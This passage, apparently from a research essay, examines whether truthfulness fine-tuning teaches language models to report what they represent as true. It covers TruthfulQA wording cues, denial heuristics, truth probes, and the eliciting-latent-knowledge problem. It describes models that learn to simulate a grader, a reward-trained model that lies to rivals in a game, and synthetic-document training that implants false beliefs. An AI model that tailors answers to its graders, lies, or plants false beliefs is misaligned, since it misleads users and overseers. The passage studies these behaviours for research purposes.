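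Removing only the corrections a model does not know is difficult because SliCK, like other methods that count a model's answers, will label a correction Unknown if the model always repeats the myth, even if it represents the myth as false. Becker and colleagues' filter would probably remove such a correction too. Yet training on these corrections could teach the model to report what it represents as true. For myths, a developer would do better to ask the model to judge the statement or to use a probe. This would also identify corrections that contradict what the model represents as true, which may have different effects from corrections it has no information about.

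All of these predictions extend results about trivia or biographies to myths. None of the underlying experiments varied whether the model had already learned the corrections in a myth dataset. The closest result comes from Becker and colleagues, whose model scored 54.4% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA after training on the original instruction data and 55.5% after training on the same data with unknown claims removed. That one-point difference could easily be chance, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model has stopped inventing answers. On a separate set of questions with false premises, training on the filtered data raised the model's refusal rate from 57% to 64%, but it also made the model refuse more questions that had good answers.

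## Which rule the examples teach: report the truth, imitate experts, or deny what sounds popular

Even if a model already represents every fact in its training examples as true, it may not learn to report what it represents as true, because several other rules would produce the same answers. For example, the model may represent "no" as the true answer to whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. But "no" is also what a careful doctor would say, what the grader believes, and what someone who denies everything that sounds like folklore would say.

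The truth rule, the expert rule, the grader rule and the denial rule give the same answers on the training examples but can give different ones on other questions. The last column of the table applies when the model represents the surprising claim as true.

| Rule | Known but misstated myth | Unknown fact | Believed myth | Surprising claim that is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: say what you represent as true | Corrects it | Abstains or guesses | Repeats it | Affirms it |
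| Expert: say what a careful source would say | Corrects it if careful sources do | Imitates an expert's answer, perhaps with invented details | Corrects it only if the model has learned that experts reject it | Affirms it if experts do |
| Grader: say what the grader believes | Corrects it unless the grader shares the myth | Guesses what the grader expects | Corrects it only if the model expects the grader to reject it | Denies it if the grader thinks it is a myth |
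| Denial: reject whatever sounds like a myth | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it | Wrongly rejects it |

Only the truth rule depends directly on whether the model itself represents a myth as false, so only it clearly predicts the strong form of the claim, that training works only on such myths. The persona hypothesis is a version of the expert rule. It usually makes the same predictions as the truth rule, but a model can represent what a group of people believes separately from what is true, as Llama 3.3 70B does with beliefs from the past. A model that followed the denial rule would reject unknown and believed myths as often as those it represents as false, so *n* would be as high as *k*.

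A model could also learn a mixture, such as denying a claim that sounds like folklore unless it strongly represents the claim as true.

### Why denial works on TruthfulQA

Most experiments on myths use TruthfulQA, where denial is a good strategy. In the newer two-choice version, Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, because many questions ask what happens if you do something harmless. A model trained on these correct answers can learn to deny claims without checking whether they are true.

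The original multiple-choice version had a different weakness. Each question had one correct answer and several wrong ones, and many of the wrong ones were paraphrases of each other. If one option says that the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking weed and another that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. A test-taker could eliminate such options or pick the odd one out. In theory, a decision tree using these two tricks would score 79.6% on a sample of 256 questions without seeing the questions, compared with 22.4% for guessing. This may be a slight overestimate because some of the hand labels it relies on were wrong. In practice, a language model applying the tricks scored 66.6%.

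These tricks work only if the model sees all the options together. The original scoring method, which Li and colleagues used to test inference-time intervention, compares the probabilities that the model gives to each answer on its own. The tricks therefore can't explain those scores, but a preference for answers worded as denials could.

In 2025 the benchmark's creators released the two-choice version, which pairs a correct answer with a false one chosen by hand to express the common misconception. They tried to match the two answers in format and length. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on this version than on the old one, and they took this as evidence that models had not been exploiting the extra options. That is weak evidence by itself, because random guessing scores 50% with two options and much less with five. The close correlation between models' scores on the two versions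 is more convincing.

In the new version, a model can still often pick the correct answer without seeing the question. Besides their own six-feature classifier, Namjoo and colleagues cite a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model that did so 83% of the time. Not all of this comes from wording, because a model can judge some answers without knowing the question. For example, one of the true answers is that watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system.

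Discounting popular answers also works well on TruthfulQA. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) adapted a principle from survey research that the best answer is often one that is more common than expected, rather than the most common one. Choosing "surprisingly likely" answers raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, and by up to 70 in some categories. The researchers applied this rule themselves, so the result shows that a model could gain a lot on this benchmark by learning something like it, but not that models learn it from truthful examples.

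Models' responses to steering and prompts also hint at denial. *Truth Forest* (2023), which introduced another steering method, includes sample answers from Llama 2 Chat. When asked whether old soldiers ever die, the unsteered model said yes. The steered model opened with "This is a common myth", then said that old soldiers can die at any age. The answer isn't wrong, since the model may have been denying the saying that old soldiers never die, but the opening is an odd reply to the question.

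In Koopman and Zuccon's tests of psychological myths, models generally endorsed the fewest myths when the user sounded very sceptical. The scepticism added no facts about psychology, so it may have led the models to use what they knew, or only made them more willing to say "false". A test made up of myths can't distinguish the two.

### How scores change after cleaning

Namjoo and colleagues tried to remove the wording cues from the two-choice version. Their procedure fits the six-feature classifier and scores each pair of answers by how much it reinforces the overall pattern:

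b_i = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}| · I[Δz_{i,f} and Δz̄_f have the same sign]

Here β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f, Δz_{i,f} is the difference in that feature between the true and false answers in pair i, and Δz̄_f is the average difference across the dataset. I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, and repeats until the classifier's AUROC is no higher than 0.53. It then puts back any pairs that don't push the AUROC above this limit.

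This left 476 of the 790 pairs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%, close to guessing. The ranking of 14 open models changed little. The rank correlation between the full and cleaned sets was 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. So the cues have little effect on which models look best, but a stable ranking doesn't show that the scores measure knowledge, since the same cues could raise every model's score.

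The cleaning also changed the mix of topics. It kept 78 of the 100 pairs labeled as misconceptions, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 3 of 16 about nutrition. A low score on the cleaned set could partly reflect the different mix of questions.

The effect on probes was larger. The researchers trained these truth classifiers on representations from nine models, using either the full or the cleaned set, and tested them on two new sets of 131 pairs. In the "flipped" set, the false answers are longer, hedged and begin with a negation, while the true answers are short, plain assertions. In the "natural" set, the researchers did not manipulate the wording.

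| Source of the representations | Flipped, trained on full set | Flipped, trained on cleaned set | Natural, trained on full set | Natural, trained on cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
| Average of all nine | 48.6% | 58.5% | 62.9% | 60.6% |

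The probe trained on Llama 3.2 3B with the full set chose the false answer almost three times out of four when that answer sounded like a denial. It had evidently learned the wording of denial along with whatever it learned about truth. Training on the cleaned set significantly improved accuracy for five of the nine models and made no significant difference on the natural set. But even the improved probes were often little better than guessing, so removing the cues did not produce a good truth detector.

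The flipped set tests only one version of the denial rule. The researchers asked a language model to write pairs in which the true answer was surprising and the false answer matched common intuition. A model that rejects popular beliefs would therefore still do well, if it didn't rely on words like "no" and "not".

### Reporting knowledge or predicting the grader

The distinction between the truth rule and the grader rule comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera there will show. Suppose a thief is going to tamper with the camera, and the system predicts for that reason that the camera will show the diamond. The system must represent the tampering in some form to make this prediction, but a person who watches the video will think the diamond is safe.

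The developers want the system to report what it represents about the vault, so they train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on cases simple enough for people to label, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these correctly. A *direct translator* puts what the system represents into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator fits the data better because it can copy their mistakes.

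The same problem arises with myths if the person who writes or grades the answers believes some of them. Outdated entries in TruthfulQA's answer key slightly favor a model that learns what the key's writers believed over one that learns what is true.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a formal result. They define an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the model's own picture of the world:

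honest answer = argmax_y P_model(y | what the model observes)

An evaluation simulator instead gives the evaluator's best guess:

simulated answer = argmax_y P_evaluator(y | what the evaluator observes)

Two results have been proved about agents that maximize their training reward under all conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of mistakes is learnable, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, assuming the training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well.

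That assumption limits what the theorem implies for fine-tuning. A short round of training probably does favor some rules, because it starts from a model's existing features and changes the weights only slightly. If the model represents truth strongly and its graders only vaguely, the truth rule may be easier to learn. The theorem shows that correct labels can't guarantee honesty, but not how often training produces a simulator.

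*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people sometimes preferred persuasive answers that agreed with a user's misconception over truthful corrections. So did the preference model for Claude 2, which predicts which answers people will favor. More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, across three large sets of human preferences, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones. Ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

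Training on human ratings can also make a model's claims diverge from its beliefs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's claims with the evidence it had seen, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The association fell from 0.575 to 0.269, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. The model's beliefs, as measured by multiple-choice questions, changed much less. So a model can learn to give answers people like while still representing the truth, and some of the myths it repeats despite representing them as false may come from this kind of training rather than from web text.

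### When the labels can't separate the rules

The same ambiguity arises with probes, where researchers can measure it. Mallen and colleagues studied models that make errors when the prompt contains "Bob". They trained probes only on prompts with another name, "Alice", where the correct answer matched the one the model was about to give, so a probe could fit the labels by tracking either. On prompts with Bob, probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output.

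Some of Bob's errors resemble popular mistakes. In one dataset, he says that the largest city in a region is its capital. But this dataset shows little about the question, because the models barely learned to make the mistake. The encouraging results come mostly from other kinds of error, such as adding one to the first digit of a sum.

A newer experiment, in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), shows that a probe can go badly wrong. Models played a game in which the prompt gives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the answer required by the game are therefore always the same with allies, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing", and always opposite with rivals.

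One version of Gemma 2 9B, trained with rewards, lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on ally prompts scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts at the final layer. Someone might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. But the same probe was an almost perfect detector of the answer the game required. Because the two labels are opposites with rivals, its two scores must sum to one:

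AUROC(required answer) = 1 − AUROC(true bit) = 1 − 0.006 = 0.994

Jayabahu trained a probe on both ally and rival prompts, where the labels sometimes disagree, and the probe identified the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. It also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Aliasing doesn't always produce the wrong reading. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes trained on ally prompts had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

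Another limit of the main experiment is that the prompt contains the secret bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt was no better than guessing up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers, so it was probably reading something the model had computed. But none of the reward-trained models learned to deceive reliably in this version, and the task is still much simpler than judging a myth.

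Training a model on truthful answers creates a similar aliasing problem, but in the model's answers rather than a probe's output. Solving it requires training or test questions on which the rules give different answers, not more corrections of the same kind.

### True claims that sound like myths

The denial rule is the easiest to test for, using true claims that sound like folklore, such as that eating lemons cures scurvy or that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. A model that has learned to report the truth will affirm such claims if it represents them as true, while a model that has learned to deny whatever sounds like folklore will reject them. The main fine-tuning and steering experiments on TruthfulQA did not test such claims separately.

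The closest precedent is *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which studied questions with false premises, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" Annotators wrote 2,365 of these, then changed as few words as possible to give each a true premise. For example, they replaced Edison with Bill Gates in "List a software that is developed by Edison." The researchers trained models to label each question as tricky or true before answering it.

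In the table, "matched questions" are the versions with true premises. Their rates are calculated from the reported accuracy and the share of false premises caught, which is possible because the two kinds of question were equally common. The ordinary questions come from a science question set.

| Model and training | False premises flagged | Matched questions wrongly flagged | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged |
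|---|---|---|---|
| MACAW-11B, before training | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| MACAW-11B, 256 pairs | 81% | 23% | 24% |
| MACAW-11B, 256 pairs and ordinary questions | 72% | 16% | 2% |
| MACAW-11B, 1,187 pairs | 89% | 15% | 13% |
| MACAW-11B, 1,187 pairs and ordinary questions | 86% | 12% | 1% |
| Jurassic-1, four pairs in the prompt | 95% | 88% | Not tested |

Jurassic-1 did best on questions with false premises, but it also flagged nearly all the matched valid questions, so it had mostly learned to flag everything. MACAW learned to tell the two kinds apart, although it too became more likely to flag valid questions.

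Adding ordinary questions to the smaller training set almost eliminated false alarms on other ordinary questions, but lowered them only from 23% to 16% on the matched questions. A developer who tested a model only on everyday questions would therefore miss most of the remaining false alarms, so a test for denial needs to include true claims that closely resemble the myths.

Hu and colleagues argue that the models already had the knowledge to reject the false premises. GPT-3, for example, said tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but when asked directly, it said tigers don't lay eggs. They did not check for this knowledge on every question. Their false premises are also mostly absurd rather than popular, so the results may not apply to myths.

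For myths, let *m* be the share of myths that a model rejects, and *s* the share of similar-sounding true claims that it rejects. The part of the improvement that depends on telling the two apart is

gain = (m_after − m_before) − (s_after − s_before)

For MACAW with 256 pairs, treating false premises as the myths, the gain is (81 − 9) − (23 − 1) = 50 percentage points. If training only makes a model more willing to say "no", both shares can rise by the same amount, making the gain zero.

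This comparison would also make *n* easier to interpret. Suppose a model has no information about a group of myths and a matching group of true claims, and after training it rejects 40% of each. Then *n* is 40%, which seems to refute the strong form of the claim, but the model has learned nothing about which claims are false. An experimenter would need to sort the true claims by what the model represented before training, as with the myths. Otherwise, the experimenter couldn't distinguish a model that denies the wombat claim because it lacks information from one that denies it because the claim sounds like folklore.

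True claims that sound like myths can't distinguish the truth rule from the expert and grader rules, because experts and graders usually affirm them too. To test for the expert rule, an experimenter could ask about obscure facts that an expert would know but the model hasn't learned. Confident invented answers would suggest the model is imitating experts, while abstention would fit the truth rule better. To test for the grader rule, the experimenter could add a consistent error to the training labels, such as marking some true claims about vitamins as myths. If the model then denied other vitamin claims that it still represented as true, but still affirmed similar claims about minerals, it would probably have learned what the grader believes.

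## What happens with myths the model represents as true

A model will keep repeating myths it represents as true if it has learned to report what it represents as true, but it might correct them if it has learned to answer like a careful source.

Few experiments cover sincere errors of this kind, because researchers often exclude them on purpose, as von Klinski and colleagues did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that falsehood detectors should target only known falsehoods, where a model says the opposite of what it believes. That makes sense for catching lies. The closest evidence on myths that a model believes comes from wrong answers about people.

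### How a model comes to hold a falsehood as true

A model can pick up a falsehood from an association, even if nobody ever wrote the falsehood down. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate this with Barack Obama. His name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. The association helps a model complete a sentence about where he studied with "Chicago", but it can also lead the model to say that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. (Obama actually taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so the example contains a small error of the same kind.)

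Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, produced such errors deliberately. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models from scratch on texts describing half of them. With probability ρ, an attribute was the one linked to the person's surname; otherwise it was random. The training text contained no errors, but when ρ was high, the models confidently gave unfamiliar people the attributes linked to their surnames. Several error detectors, including linear probes, worked well at ρ = 0 and poorly at ρ = 0.9.

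The researchers found a similar pattern in large models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They couldn't control the associations there, so they estimated them from Wikipedia:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J measures the overlap between the set of articles that mention the things named in the question and the set that mention the things named in the model's answer. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no articles. As J rose, the models gave higher confidence ratings and repeated the same answer more often over ten attempts. This is not necessarily a fault, because a strong association can also lead to the right answer. The detector results are better evidence of a problem, because the detectors had to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the two open models where Wang and colleagues could test detectors that read activations, most did barely better than guessing when J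 was highest.

Myths differ from these errors because people state them outright, and other people write corrections. How much a correction helps may depend on its wording. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B on documents about invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with warnings that the story was false. They then asked 50 questions per claim and measured how often the model's answers treated it as true:

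| What the model received | Answers treating the claim as true |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that call the claim a myth in their own sentences (two claims) | 0% and 7% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

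An article that repeats a myth at length and labels it false elsewhere could therefore strengthen the myth, while a sentence like "cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis" probably wouldn't. This is an inference from short, concentrated training on one claim at a time, whereas a model's original training mixes a myth and its corrections with everything else. One of the researchers recalled an unpublished test in which half of the documents supported the claim and half plainly denied it, and the model rejected the more outlandish claims almost completely. But training on the documents with warnings had the strongest effect on the most plausible claims, and most myths are plausible.

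### Sorting errors by what they depend on

Cheang and colleagues wanted to separate errors that come from an association with the person in the question from errors where the model has nothing to go on. They took 12,293 questions from Wikidata, a public database, about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answer them. They sorted the answers as follows:

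1. Run the model normally and record P, its probabilities for the next token.
2. Run it again while blocking attention to the person's name, so that later words can't draw information from it. Record the new probabilities, Q.
3. Measure how far the probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Average this divergence over all the correct answers. A wrong answer with a higher divergence than this average is an *associated* error, and any other wrong answer is *unassociated*.

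The divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the name made no difference to the answer, JS is zero.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland. It would probably name some American city whoever the question was about, so blocking her name changes little. But if the model says Obama was born in Chicago, blocking "Barack Obama" should change the answer considerably.

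Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated, compared with 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend on a fairly strict cutoff. Because it is an average, many correct answers must fall below it too, and the unassociated group probably includes errors that partly depend on the name.

### The same path as correct recall

When a model recalls a fact about a person, its early layers build up information at the person's name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last word of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each stage in turn and measured how much the answer changed. The stages that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors, but much less for unassociated ones.

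Part of this result was guaranteed because the researchers had sorted the errors by attention to the name. The early and late stages are better evidence because the sorting didn't use them. Activations at the last word also differed between the groups. At layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity between two prompts (1 means the same direction) was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but about 0.5 for unassociated errors. So the activations for unassociated errors varied less with the person and stayed closer to a common pattern set by the wording of the question.

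Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true.

Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular people, Llama answered 5% of questions correctly, made associated errors on 1% and made unassociated errors on 94%. For the most popular people, it answered 52% correctly, made associated errors on 14% and made unassociated errors on 34%. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors for the least popular people and 29% for the most popular. Most myths are about familiar things like knuckles, heart attacks and the brain, so they may be more like the errors about popular people than the errors about obscure ones.

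### Detecting these errors and training a model to refuse

If associated errors follow the same path as correct answers, detectors should have trouble telling them apart. Cheang and colleagues trained and tested detectors separately for each kind of error, always against correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
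| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last word to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed gave 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones. An experimenter who looks for believed myths by repeating a question would have the same difficulty. Still, 0.69 is clearly better than guessing, so the activations contained some information about which answers were wrong.

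Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, keeping its answers, and 1,000 it had answered wrongly, replacing its answers with refusals. The model learned to refuse 82% of new questions of the same kind when the wrong answers were unassociated errors, but only 33% when they were associated errors.

The model trained to refuse unassociated errors also refused 28% of associated ones, but it was no more likely to refuse these than questions it had originally answered correctly, 29.5% of which it refused. In the surname experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The more strongly surnames were linked to attributes, the less often the models said it. This problem occurred in models with a billion parameters as well as those with 100 million.

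Applying these results to myths is an inference, because the questions were about family members and birth dates, and most people's birthdays aren't the subject of popular misconceptions. Cheang and colleagues also didn't ask the model in other ways whether its wrong answers were right, so in some associated errors the model may be misstating a fact it represents correctly. Their sorting shows what an answer depends on, which is not quite the same as what the model represents as true. The difficulty for training probably does carry over to myths. A model needs some internal difference between an error and a fact to treat them differently, and there may be very little difference when it represents a myth as true.

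### Truth probes tend to follow the model's own judgement

An accurate truth probe might be detecting whether an answer is correct or whether the model would judge it correct, since the two usually agree. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines the cases where they differ.

Lu gave four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters mathematics problems and questions about actors in films, and sampled eight answers per question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each, asked the model whether it believed each was correct, and kept only the pairs with confident verdicts. The useful cases are wrong answers the model endorsed and correct answers it rejected. A probe that detects correctness should score the rejected correct answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

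Lu computed the mean difference between correct and incorrect answers in one subject and used it to score answers in the other. In all eight tests, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher than the rejected correct ones, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

A simplified version of Lu's algebra explains how this can happen. Let o be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and let s be +1 if the model endorses the answer and −1 if it rejects it. Suppose the activation, apart from noise, is

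x = α o v_o + β s v_s

where v_o and v_s are the directions for correctness and self-judgement, and α and β are their strengths. When correctness and judgement agree, a correct answer differs from an incorrect one by 2(αv_o + βv_s), so a probe learns a mixture of the two directions. Along that mixture, an endorsed wrong answer scores higher than a rejected correct one by

4β²|v_s|² − 4α²|v_o|²

If self-judgement leaves the stronger trace, this value is positive, and the probe's output matches the model's judgement wherever that judgement conflicts with correctness. Lu also estimated the two directions separately and tested them on TruthfulQA and MMLU without further training. The self-judgement direction ranked answers by the model's verdicts better than chance in all 16 tests, but the correctness direction failed to rank them by correctness in any.

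Lu deliberately selected conflicts, so these results don't show how often a model endorses a wrong answer. They are encouraging for sorting myths by what a model represents, because that requires a probe that follows the model's judgement. They also partly address Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's worry about training such probes on human labels. But such a probe will score a myth the model represents as true as true, so it can't be used to detect that the model is wrong.

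High probe scores on TruthfulQA are weak evidence that models represent few myths as true. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes separated correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 in 11 models. The 0.80 came from the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and little factual knowledge. Much of that score more likely reflects the wording of the answers than knowledge of which are true, although Cho and colleagues did check for length and some other surface features. Probes trained on one dataset also transferred poorly to others, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66.

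In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that probes that caught a model behaving harmfully against its own values mostly missed one that had learned to justify the same behaviour as good. This result concerns a value judgement in small models, so it is only an analogy for factual myths.

### Belief at the moment of answering

What a model represents as true can also change with context. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied retraction, where a model takes back an answer immediately after giving it, without being asked to. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer Hillary Clinton. Yang and Jia included a wrong answer in their study only if the model contradicted it when asked separately, in this case by saying that Clinton was born somewhere else.

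Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of such answers on one dataset and 15% on another. Two other models retracted between 1.5% and 13%. Yang and Jia then applied truth probes trained on ordinary trivia and science questions. The probes were poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. Models tended not to retract answers that the probes scored as true, even when those answers were wrong.

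Yang and Jia used steering to show that this signal affects behaviour. They shifted the activations at the end of the answer along the mean difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers. Shifting them toward "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, both right and wrong, while shifting them toward "correct" almost stopped retraction.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama to confirm right answers and retract wrong ones. On the first dataset, it then retracted 85% of wrong answers, up from 26%, but the share of justified retractions fell from 90% to 78%. The original probes separated right answers from wrong ones better after this training, so it had made the internal signal more accurate as well as changing what the model said.

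The model could recognise every one of these answers as wrong when asked in another way, so they are closer to myths that a model knows are false but still repeats than to sincere errors. An experimenter who applied a probe only while the model was answering would class them as believed, and would wrongly count their correction as evidence against the strong form of the claim. It is safer to count a myth as believed only if the model also affirms it when asked separately and answers related questions as if it were true.

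### What truthfulness training could do to a believed myth

After truthfulness training on other topics, a model that represents a myth as true could repeat it as before, state it more firmly, decline to answer, or deny it because the question sounds like folklore. Nobody has tested this on myths that a model was shown to represent as true before training, so the evidence for each outcome is indirect.

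The best-supported outcome is that the model repeats the myth unchanged. After training aimed directly at associated errors, Llama still answered two thirds of the questions that tend to produce them. Steering toward abstention also had little effect on confident errors about people, places and works. These experiments measured refusals, so they don't show that the model gave the same wrong answer as before. But there is little reason to expect a better answer if the training contained no information about the subject.

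Training that strengthens a model's truth signal could also make the model state a myth more firmly, since it would strengthen the signal for myths the model represents as true. When Yang and Jia steered Llama toward "correct", the share of answers after which it stopped immediately rose from 74% to 99% on one dataset, so it had little chance to reconsider. Their fine-tuned model also learned to add a phrase confirming any answer it didn't retract, and it failed to retract 15% of its wrong answers on that dataset. However, the model could recognise these errors in other contexts. No experiment has measured whether a model becomes more emphatic about a myth it represents as true.

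The model does abstain, but not selectively. If the refusal rates after training on unassociated errors also held for the most popular people, then out of 100 questions the model would avoid about 4 associated errors and 28 unassociated ones, and would lose about 15 correct answers. A developer might accept that trade because of the unassociated errors, but the model would lose roughly four correct answers for each associated error it avoided.

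Training can teach a model a habit of denial, as the experiments on false premises showed. That habit would correct the model's answer to a myth question even if the model had no information about the myth. When Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write false answers to myth questions in the style of denials, they had to warn it repeatedly that a denial tends to be true. For example, "ostriches don't hide this way" is the right answer to whether ostriches bury their heads in sand.

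The result may also depend on whether the training examples contradict what the model represents as true. If the model already represents every correction in the dataset as true, the truth rule fits all of them. A correction of a myth that the model represents as true fits the expert, grader and denial rules, but not the truth rule. Each such example therefore trains the model away from outputting what it represents as true, even though the label is accurate.

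Correcting a myth the model represents as true may also make the model misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that fine-tuning on false facts can have this effect, and they point out that a model can't distinguish an accurate update from a false fact when its prior knowledge contradicts the update. But they trained on claims that were actually false, so it is still an inference that correcting a myth would do similar harm.

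### Whether imitating experts could correct a believed myth

If the strong form of the claim is true, training on other topics never corrects a myth the model represents as true. The best counterexample would be a model that represents a myth as true but has also learned from its training text that experts reject it. Such a model might answer that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis but, when asked what rheumatologists have found, answer that they have found no link. If training on unrelated myths taught it to answer as an expert would, it could start giving the right answer about knuckles while still representing the myth as true.

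The persona hypothesis allows for this, because Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field agree on. The model would have to keep the experts' view separate from what it represents as true, as Llama 3.3 70B does with beliefs from the past.

There is some evidence that training can teach a model to choose between two conflicting claims it has stored according to who made them. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots, each attributed to one of two news outlets. Further training examples, which named no outlet, matched one outlet's descriptions more often than the other's. The models learned to follow the more reliable outlet. But because the chatbots were invented, the models had no earlier belief about them for that outlet to override.

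An expert opinion in the prompt can override a model's own answer. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) told models that someone had endorsed a particular answer to a mathematics, law or medical question. Even when the endorsed answer was wrong, the models moved toward it, and they moved further when the source was more expert. In the counterexample, though, the model would have to recall the experts' view from its original training, without a reminder in the prompt.

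The main doubt is whether models are often in this state. A model trained on many expert sources that reject a myth will probably represent the myth as false. This state seems most likely when the myth is very common and only a few technical sources reject it. Even then, the model may be able to recite the experts' view without applying it to an ordinary question, much as the models taught new biomedical facts could recite them but not combine them.

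To settle this, researchers could ask a model in separate conversations whether each myth is true and what specialists say about it. They would keep the myths that the model affirms and that a probe also scores as true, and divide them into those the model labels as rejected by specialists and those it doesn't. After training the model on unrelated myths, they would compare the two groups. If the model then corrected mainly the myths it had labeled as rejected by specialists, and still affirmed true claims that sound like folklore, it would probably have learned to imitate experts, and the strong form would be false as stated.

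A defender of the strong form could reply that a model that can report the experts' view already has the information it needs. That is fair, and the claim could be reworded to say that training works only when the model has some information against the myth. But this version is almost trivial, because examples that share no facts with a myth can't supply such information, and without it only luck or a habit of denial could produce a correction. The original claim is more interesting because it says the model must represent the myth as false, whereas training might also work on a model that only knows what experts think.

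## Whether training can replace a believed myth

Training a model on other topics can't supply a correction it has never learned, but developers can also train it on the correction itself. If a model represents the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis as true, developers could give it thousands of texts that treat the myth as false. If this worked, it would show that developers can correct believed myths directly. It wouldn't refute the strong form of the claim, because the lesson would not have spread from unrelated examples.

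### Implanting a claim with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the closest experiment, but in the opposite direction. They trained models to replace true claims with false ones, using a method called synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, think of specific documents of each type, then write and revise them.
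3. Mix 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web texts.
4. Train the model to predict this text, as in its original training.

Researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were invented news events, and others contradicted basic science. In one, gravity weakens with the cube of the distance rather than the square.

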